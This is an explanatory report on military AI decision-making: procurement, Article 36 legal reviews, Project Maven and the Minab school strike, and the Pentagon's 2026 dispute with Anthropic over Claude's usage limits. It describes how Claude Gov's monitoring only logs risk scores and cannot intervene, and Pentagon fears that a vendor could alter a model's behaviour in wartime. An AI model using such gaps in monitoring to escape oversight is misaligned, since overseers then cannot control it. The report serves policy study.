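# Where governments decide on military AI: procurement, doctrine and deployment

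## How a military AI system gets from an idea to use

Military AI is software that uses machine learning or similar methods for military work. It ranges from chatbots that draft office memos to programs that pick out targets in drone video. Some of it runs autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator.

A government adopts a military AI system through a chain of decisions, which different people make, sometimes years apart. Part of the chain is procurement, or buying. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) describes the American version as the process by which the defence department develops and buys goods and services from contractors. Doctrine is published military guidance on how forces fight and use their equipment. Deployment means sending a system to units for use in an actual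 operation.

| Step | What someone decides | Where the decision is on record | Who usually signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Need | Which military problem to solve, and how urgently | Requirement document or ranked list of problems | Service chief or senior military board |
| 2. Budget | How much to spend, on what, in which year | Budget request, then the law that provides the money | Defence and finance ministers propose; the legislature votes |
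| 3. Contract | Who builds it, at what price, on what terms | Contract or prototype agreement | Contracting officer, under a program executive |
| 4. Testing and legal review | Whether it works, whether it is lawful, within what limits | Test report; legal opinion | Test authority; ministry or military lawyer |
| 5. Policy and doctrine | What general rules cover systems of this type | Directive; field manual | Minister or deputy; senior officer in charge of doctrine |
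| 6. Deployment | Where, when and against what the forces may use it | Deployment order; rules of engagement | Minister or senior commander |

Programs often don't follow this order. A directive may be ten years older than the drone it governs, and forces at war sometimes field a system before writing the requirement for it.

### One drone, six steps

Suppose an army's strike drones keep missing because the enemy jams the radio link to the pilot in the last kilometre. The army's staff write a requirement that brigades must be able to hit armoured vehicles after the link fails. This is already a decision about safety, because no pilot can call off the attack once the link is lost. Nobody has yet set a limit on how often the drone may mistake a farm truck for a tank.

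In the United States, requirements documents went through a system of joint approvals until late 2025. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg then ended that system by signing the Department of War's memo *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Each service now settles its own requirements, except where a statute calls for joint approval. A council of senior officers ranks the problems that the services share. A new board, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, turns the top-ranked problems into budget instructions and can order programs to start or stop. Feinberg ruled out any new layer of review that might slow fielding.

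Next the army needs money for its drone, which enters the budget as a small part of a larger line. The Department of War's research budget list for fiscal 2027, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), gives each line a number, a name and an amount. The request for one Army line, "Unmanned Aerial Systems Launched Effects Advanced Technology Development", is $33.1 million. Target-recognition software for a single drone would not be listed separately within a line like that, so a legislator who wanted to attach a condition to the software would first have to learn that it was there.

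The contract sets the terms, and at the Pentagon portfolio acquisition executives are now in charge of this step. Under the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, they can direct programs, move money and adjust a system's features. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* reports that lawmakers like the new posts but hesitate to loosen the budget structure for them, because they doubt that the department uses its present powers well. Sellers also set terms. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a study by a US Navy engineering officer, points out that commercial licences can confine software to particular programs, users or environments. In the invented case, the company agrees to supply 500 drones and five years of software updates but does not share its training images.

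So the army's testers have to film their own tanks, trucks and tractors. American testers would do the same, because the Pentagon's test manual for AI, which Courtney summarises, requires government test data that is independent of the contractor's training data. Under the manual, testers examine the model alone, then the model inside the machine, then the whole system in operational conditions. Say the drone holds its lock on a tank 19 times in 20 in open country, and 14 times in 20 in rain among houses. Courtney found that each US service judges whether a result like 19 in 20 is enough by its own standards of evidence, and that one service's certification of a model carries no formal weight with the others. The invented army's lawyer approves the drone for open country and clear weather, on the understanding that a pilot chooses every target.

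General policy applies at the fifth step. Directives bind the ministry's own staff, while doctrine sets out how units should fight with the equipment they have. Examples of directives are the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons and the British defence ministry's JSP 936 on AI. The invented ministry requires a minister's signature for any autonomous weapon, but this drone does not need one because a pilot picks the target and the software only follows it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, makes the same distinction. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not count a weapon as autonomous if it merely locks on to a target chosen beforehand.

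Then a commander orders the drones forward and issues rules of engagement, the instructions on when troops may use force and against what. The legal scholar Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that these rules should include the lawyer's limits on the weather and terrain in which the drones may be used. If the officers who draft the rules never see the legal review, those limits don't reach the troops.

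### The legal review of new weapons

The lawyer's role in the fourth step has its legal basis in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that applies to that state. During the drafting, some governments proposed that an international body make this determination, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. The treaty left each state to review its own weapons.

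More than 170 states are parties, including Germany, Britain, Ukraine and China. The United States and Israel are not, but both review weapons, the United States as a matter of department policy. The United States denies that the article reflects customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty too. Yet Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews. The ICRC also derives a duty to review from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must respect the laws of war and ensure that others respect them. Buchan agrees, but thinks this duty is narrower because it requires a review only before a weapon reaches the field, and only against the laws of war.

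The treaty prescribes no procedure for the legal review. A standing committee, a single official or, in principle, a battlefield commander with a legal adviser can do it, though Buchan doubts that a commander could manage it for complex AI. The reviewer considers only whether the weapon's normal or expected use is lawful, not every conceivable misuse, and leaves cost and ethics to others. The reviewer may find that use lawful, unlawful, or lawful under certain conditions. A state that buys a weapon from abroad must reach its own conclusion rather than adopt the seller's.

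Lawyers disagree about how much software the article covers. Buchan counts as a "means of warfare" any equipment that directly affects a force's power to attack, even if it is not itself a weapon. On that reading, a program that proposes targets to human analysts needs a review, but one that maps terrain does not. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so software needs a review there only if it is an integral part of a weapon. Recognition software inside a drone plainly is, but a program at headquarters that passes target lists to many weapons is a harder case, and an American lawyer could reasonably conclude that it needs no review.

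Software also makes the review itself harder. An artillery shell will behave next year much as it did on the test range, so a lawyer can base an opinion on the test results. The ICRC argues that a reviewer of an autonomous weapon must likewise be able to understand, predict and explain what it will do. Buchan lists the obstacles to this. Developers of neural networks cannot always explain why a system produced a given result, so a good test score may be partly luck. The training data may be thin or biased. A system that keeps learning in service can develop behaviour that no tester saw. An enemy can alter a school bus's appearance so that the software classifies it as a military transport.

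A long run of successes under realistic conditions is evidence that software is not just lucky, even if nobody can explain why it succeeds. But war brings conditions that nobody has recorded, and a reviewer who does not know why the software succeeds cannot tell which of those conditions will affect it.

Buchan argues that if engineers cannot satisfy the reviewer, the reviewer should restrict the system to defensive use, stable environments or constant human control, and reject it if none of these restrictions works. The ICRC argues that a weapon whose effects its users cannot understand or predict may be inherently indiscriminate and therefore already unlawful, and that national reviews are no substitute for a new treaty. Governments usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot count how often reviewers have rejected an AI weapon.

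### After the last review

Six months into service, crews complain that the hypothetical drone loses its target behind trees. The company sends an update that makes the software find and attack the nearest vehicle of the same type if it loses the one the pilot chose. The airframe and budget stay the same, and the existing contract covers updates. But the software now selects a target, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. The lawyer approved the drone on the assumption that a pilot would choose the target, and the minister whose signature the directive requires doesn't know about the change.

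On paper, the law covers changes made after a weapon's first review. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again when a software change affects how it selects or engages targets. Buchan asks whether the change is material, which would include reworking a defensive cyber program to pursue attackers into their own networks but not making a drone lighter to save fuel. Australia intends to conduct legal reviews throughout an autonomous weapon's life, though Buchan thinks the treaty does not require this. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which also keep changing after development.

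All these tests depend on someone noticing the change, suspecting that it matters and sending it to the lawyers. An engineer or program manager is usually best placed to notice, but a new review would delay their schedule. American policy has added to the pressure to avoid delay. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered arrangements with AI vendors that would put their latest models into use within 30 days of public release. Courtney contrasts this with the three to six months or more that the services routinely take to authorise software for their networks, a process separate from legal review. The test manual requires program managers to detect and respond to deviations in a fielded system's performance, but Courtney observes that the monthly reports Hegseth ordered concentrate on new capabilities, not on fielded systems that drift out of specification.

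A new use can have the same effect without any new code. For example, an army might take a drone that its lawyer approved for open country and fly it over a town. Britain's published policy calls for a further review after any change in a system's use or capability, but a commander under fire may not think of flying over a town as a change in use.

The update also shifts work onto the commander. When a pilot chose each target, someone could check each one. The ICRC's position is that, with the new software, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and time it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. That is possible for ten minutes over an empty road, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for two hours over a market town. A timer that switches the weapon off does not fulfil this duty. If another available weapon would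 let a human step in and spare civilians, the law may require the commander to use that one.

### What makes a safety rule hold

A safety requirement is a binding condition on a system's reliability, testing, human control, lawful use or monitoring. Each of the six steps is a decision point, where a named person or body can approve, change or refuse the system. Somebody could impose a safety requirement at any of these points. Whether the requirement holds depends on who can refuse the system, how early they can refuse it, who can override them, and whether outsiders can see what happened. Leverage here means the power to make a safety requirement bind.

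A Pentagon manual requires testers to use data independent of the contractor's. Testers can withhold a good report before the system reaches the field, which is fairly early. But Courtney reports that Hegseth's January 2026 memo set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. The board could waive this rule, which rests on the manual alone. It belongs to the same department that wants the system, and it can grant a waiver without public notice. Even if it never does, the rule is weaker because everyone involved knows that it could.

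Suppose Congress wrote the same words into the law that funds the drone, barring money for production until testers have run the software on independent data and sent the results to the defence committees. Congress itself would then be withholding the money, before the army owned a single production model. The condition would be public, and only another act of Congress could lift it, because the board has no power over a statute. The test results might stay secret, but committee members would see them. This version passes, though it would still not cover the update six months later unless whoever drafted it had thought of updates.

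Legislatures differ in how much control they have over military purchases. The US Congress rewrites the defence budget line by line. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $3.2 billion less in discretionary funding for selected weapon systems in fiscal 2027 than the Pentagon had requested. In Germany, a parliamentary committee also votes on each large contract before the ministry signs it, so members can refuse a particular drone from a particular company. Britain's Parliament approves defence spending in broad totals and does not vote on individual contracts. Its members can embarrass a minister over a missing test, for example, but they exert influence mainly through questions, often after ministers have decided.

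### What outsiders can see

Outsiders who study these decisions rely mostly on budget documents, contract notices and directives. Budget documents contain the most information, but they can be misleading. In fiscal 2026, three of the Army's early research lines had artificial intelligence in their names and totaled $68.2 million. All three are blank in the Department of War's 2027 request. A reader can't tell from the request whether the Army dropped the work or moved it into lines with other names.

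Budget categories also change. The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own category in the 2026 request, at $13.4 billion, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. A year later, the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* listed $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", to be funded outside the regular annual appropriations. The two categories do not match, so the difference between the figures does not show how much spending on autonomy grew.

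The Pentagon requested $343.7 billion for research in 2027, including $58.7 billion under "Classified Programs". That is about a sixth of the total, much the same share as the year before. The heading covers satellites, aircraft and software, and outsiders can't work out how much of the money is for AI. About $52.3 billion of the Air Force's 2027 request is money for other agencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*, and much of it goes to secret intelligence programs. Officials can also withhold details without classifying them. The Air Force now marks the quantities it plans to buy in two hypersonic missile programs as controlled information, which will make the programs harder to track, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency*.

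A contract notice typically names the buyer, the winner and the price, and describes the product in a sentence or two. The clauses on permitted use, access for testers and updates are in the contract itself, which governments and companies seldom publish. A directive sets out who has the authority to approve a weapon and what that person must check first. Governments most often withhold the test reports, waivers and legal reviews that would show whether those checks were made.

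## Project Maven: a Pentagon targeting system started by memo

Project Maven began in 2017 as a small Pentagon effort to label objects in drone video. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, now lets American commanders find a target, choose a weapon and order a strike from one screen. Palantir, an American data-analysis software company, builds the system.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a typical strike. Computer-vision models scan live video from drones and satellites and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user picks one, compares the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, answer users' questions and look for patterns in the detections. By 2024,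 the version used by Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

American policy may not require a legal review of Maven, because it is a headquarters program that serves many weapons. That leaves more of the checking to the people who control its funding, contracts and access to military networks, and those people have changed several times.

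### A memo and a team of six

Deputy Secretary Bob Work created the project on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. Work wanted software that would pick out objects in video from the campaign against the Islamic State. He told the team to fit it into existing military programs in 90-day sprints. The under secretary for intelligence would oversee the team, which would also report to Work monthly.

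Work appointed the general counsel's office, the Joint Staff and the services to a steering group. He sent a copy of the memo to the director of operational test and evaluation, the Pentagon's independent tester, but did not include that office in the group. He also did not set an accuracy standard for the algorithms to meet before analysts relied on them. That omission probably seemed minor because, at that stage, a missed truck meant that an analyst had to look again.

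Project Maven's initial funding was $70 million, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, helped the team find AI specialists outside the usual defence contractors. Marine colonel Drew Cukor said in a 2017 Department of Defense news story that the team would start with 38 classes of objects. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team began with six members and its software was soon in use against the Islamic State, while most defence programs take years or decades to reach a battlefield.

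Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against the company's work on military AI. Google had the power to refuse the work and used it, but its decision didn't bind any other company. Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner ever since.

### The Pentagon's AI office

While Maven grew inside the intelligence office, the Pentagon was building a central office for AI, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces it to section 238 of the defence policy law for fiscal 2019 and a Pentagon memo of 27 June 2018. The new office answered to the department's chief information officer, while Maven stayed with the intelligence under secretary. The office was to coordinate AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year,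 and its first missions included predictive maintenance and disaster relief.

On 8 December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a successor, the Office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), which would report directly to her. The CDAO's own history lists the Joint AI Center, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer and the data platform Advana as its four parts.

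The Biden administration divided responsibility for Maven in 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the computer-vision models that detected targets. The CDAO paid for the licences for the Smart System, the software in which commanders saw those targets, and managed its text functions. The intelligence under secretary kept some duties. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* dates the NGA's designation of Maven as a program of record, with its own continuing budget line, to 7 November 2023.

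The same article says that Biden appointees in the CDAO held back AI development until 2025 because of concerns about safety and reliability. If so, the office was for a time both a buyer of military AI and a check on its development.

### How demand made Maven hard to give up

In late May 2024 the CDAO moved the Smart System from prototype to production. Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* puts the contract's value at up to $480 million over five years, with a first order of $153 million. The government is not committed to spending the full $480 million. In *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, Albon (2024) reported that the contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function: Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and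 Transportation.

One year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Officials attributed the increase to expected demand, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). According to CSIS, the contract with the raised ceiling was for Maven as a whole, and the Pentagon added Smart System work to it only in autumn 2025. The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to what the Smart System itself cost.

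Officials have since reported rapid growth in users. As head of the CDAO, Stanley (2026) gave Congress one user count in *Written Statement for the Record*. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes two others from James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering.

| Date | Reported users of the Smart System | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Hundreds of licences, with thousands planned | Defense Daily; Albon |
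| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Harper |
| May 2026 | Over 50,000 | Stanley |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Harper |

The user counts are hard to reconcile. Stanley wrote in May that the number of users had quadrupled, apparently since the Iran war began in February, but Mazol's figure for January was already about 50,000. Perhaps one counted accounts and the other counted people who logged in. Either way, the number at least quadrupled between May 2025 and September 2026.

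Commanders had good reasons to want Maven. Stanley told Congress that analysts used to switch between eight disconnected screens, and that Maven's engineers worked alongside troops to learn how they made decisions. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the system matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. This is impressive evidence about speed and staffing. CSIS writes that the system speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but offers no comparable figure for how often the faster process selects the wrong target.

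As Maven spread, it replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). European Command is turning it into a replacement for its older common map of the battlefield. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps made accounts available across its units from 1 October 2026. Commanders who come to distrust Maven in 2026 may no longer have the older systems to go back to, as they did in 2024.

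Training came later than the software. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* quotes the official in charge of a training plan, who said the system was "being fielded so fast" that instructors had to hurry. The Army held classes for instructors on 23–27 February 2026, and the Iran war began the next day.

Palantir and the NATO Communications and Information Agency completed the sale of a NATO version of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, that Poland had since signed its own contract.

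### Two memos from Feinberg

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The office no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary, which the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion". Retired general Jack Shanahan, who led both Project Maven and the Joint AI Center at their start, said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. The Congressional Research Service also notes that senior officials reportedly said the Defense Innovation Unit's influence had been impeded by reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. In the policy law for fiscal 2024, Congress ordered that the unit's director report directly to the secretary.

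Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, takes the opposite view in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Mapes says the office no longer has to run its own business staff, can concentrate on delivery and has become more prominent. Supporters of the move also argue that it connects research with fielding. Mapes works under Michael and had little freedom to call the move a mistake, but later events partly support the claim. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 gave the CDAO seven priority projects, and the office gained control of Maven in March.

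Feinberg ordered that transfer in his second memo, dated 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began. He told officials to make the Smart System a program of record by the end of September. He also told them to move its administration and oversight from the NGA to the CDAO, and its contracts to an existing Army agreement. He wrote that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", which suggests he was not convinced that such standards already applied throughout. Michael's office could adjust the deadlines if any step threatened to interrupt service to troops.

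Michael's office also replaced the NGA as authorising official, the official who decides whether a system may run on military networks. The under secretary responsible for fielding Maven is now also responsible for that permission, which a separate agency could have withheld before March 2026. The CDAO has therefore become better able to deliver AI, but its move made an independent refusal less likely. In its current mission statement, the CDAO promises "calculated risks" and an end to "bureaucratic inertia".

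No combatant command publicly objected to the second memo. Northern Command welcomed it, Transportation Command said it had no concerns, and most of the others declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official warned that if Palantir's product became the platform for all command and control, the Pentagon would be tied to it for a decade. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University thought the new status was a way to make the services take on training and maintenance. She also thought Maven had grown so quickly because it had "very little structure", and wondered whether making it a formal program would stifle it.

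The formal program gives Congress more influence over Maven, because a program of record has its own line in the budget, where legislators can find it and attach conditions. Congress had funded Maven before, but executive officials had made each of the main decisions about it. The request for fiscal 2027 includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access to the Smart System, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). That one-year request exceeds the ceiling the Pentagon set in 2025 for the whole period through 2029. Legislators could make some of the money depend on a test or a rule about old intelligence, but they would find it hard to refuse the request outright because more than 100,000 people use the system.

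It is unclear whether the Pentagon met Feinberg's deadline. In August it had a new program director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, but an official said the department was still evaluating its options. Eight days before the deadline, Harper said Feinberg had ordered the transition but did not describe it as finished.

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven merged radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to hit each target and proposed how to attack.

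A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets long before, so the time spent checking each one was not necessarily limited to 86 seconds, but the pace limited how many old entries anyone could recheck. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is military.

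### The school in Minab

On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. Iranian officials say that more than 175 children and teachers died.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separated the school from the base starting sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

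Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. Later reports agree that the target data were out of date, and WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* says Central Command took the strike's coordinates from those data. The reports differ on why nobody caught the error.

Drawing on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the base was probably on a list of fixed targets analysts had built over decades. Human reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. On this account, AI was more likely to have prevented the strike than to have caused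 it. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN reported in July, citing three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the target database. The Los Angeles Times also found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

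These accounts are compatible. People recorded the site wrongly, software flagged the age of the record, and people overrode the software. Some press reports also blame over-reliance on AI, which is harder to assess. It could mean that officers trusted a target because Maven displayed it, or only that Maven let them take on more targets than they could check. The public evidence better supports the second reading, but most of it comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect the program, their colleagues or themselves.

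In April DefenseScoop reported that Palantir was referring all questions about Maven to the Pentagon. The Pentagon holds the records that could show whether the software contributed to the strike.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. The formal investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the case complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that on 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified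 account within a week, and that the Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. One of CNN's sources said that officials had known within days how the mistake happened.

### Earlier decisions that might have prevented the strike

If CNN's sources are right, the last good chance came when officials chose to bypass the warnings, which the platform evidently allowed. If it had blocked the release of any target with expired intelligence until a named officer signed for it, someone would have had to look at Minab again or take responsibility for not looking. Central Command could have imposed such a rule without buying anything.

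The size of the opening attack also mattered. Analysts could not update all the old records before it began, and a shorter list of targets or a later date would have given them more time. That alone might not have been enough, because the base next to the school was a real military target that would probably have stayed on a shorter list, and someone would still have had to notice the wall.

Earlier, the Pentagon could have asked for different software. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. The CDAO's 2024 production contract was a natural place to require that the software automatically reopen old target records when new imagery arrived. The technology existed, since one surveillance tool had already detected the changes in Minab. Without the full contract, outsiders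 can't tell whether anyone proposed such a requirement. It would have helped only if the contract covered the database that held the old record.

Other decisions in Maven's history seem less important here. Google's departure changed the supplier. The CDAO's move changed who could refuse the system, but no published evidence connects it to the strike. Feinberg's promise of rigorous testing came nine days too late, and even a strict test of Maven's detection models would not have found an outdated entry in a separate target list.

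The public still does not know whether the military used Maven to identify the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon this on 12 March. The New Arab's account does not identify the platform that gave the warnings as Maven or name the officials who ignored them. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had requested the computer-vision comparison.

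## The Pentagon and Anthropic: safety limits written into a contract

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes Claude, the language model that first answered users' questions in Maven. Its terms barred two military uses, and in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded it from the military's supply chain as a security risk. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits have made public some emails, memos and contract terms that would normally stay secret.

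### The original terms

Much of this detail comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The usage limits applied throughout, and officials did not treat them as a security problem.

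Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to follow certain values, running software that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and making customers accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The usage policy for military work was looser than the commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare would include letting Claude identify a target and launch a strike by itself. The companies that offered Claude on their platforms had agreed to this policy, so the limits applied to the Pentagon through its contractors. Anthropic could not see how the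 military used the model and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for office chatbots. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses".

Hegseth made this demand general policy in his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026. Under a heading favouring "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

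Under an "any lawful use" term, the only limits on the customer are legal ones, such as statutes, the Constitution and the laws of war. The Pentagon's own policies are less secure, because the department can rewrite them without asking Congress or a vendor that relied on them when it accepted the term. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the department's directive on autonomous weapons five months later.

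Between December and early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded draft clauses by email. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, an objection that better models might remove. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", a concern that better models would only increase, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

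Two episodes hardened the Pentagon's position. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but Michael described the offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". His objection was reasonable, since commanders would not want to call a supplier for permission during an attack. With an unconditional ban, planners would at least have known in advance what they could not rely on.

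The second episode began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January and the contractor as Palantir. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

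Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep using and the second that the Pentagon needed it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February but accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

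The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth declared Anthropic a security risk and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. He also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The United States was still using Anthropic as a supplier when the war with Iran began the following day.

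### The designation

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two laws that let the department exclude risky suppliers. The government's reasons came largely from a four-page memo that Michael had finished the day before. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He said the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

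Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under the older of the two laws. The recommendation to Hegseth relied on an analysis from the chief information officer, and the government later conceded procedural errors. Both laws also require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Refusing to renew the contract would have been a less intrusive measure, but Lin found nothing in the record about which measures anyone had considered.

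On the morning of 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe that Michael thought then that Amodei was a saboteur. The chief information officer nevertheless ordered the military to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because Congress assigned cases under the 2018 law to a single appeals court, the D.C. Circuit.

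| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously alter, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who decided | Judge Lin, Northern District of California | Judges Katsas and Rao, with Judge Henderson dissenting |
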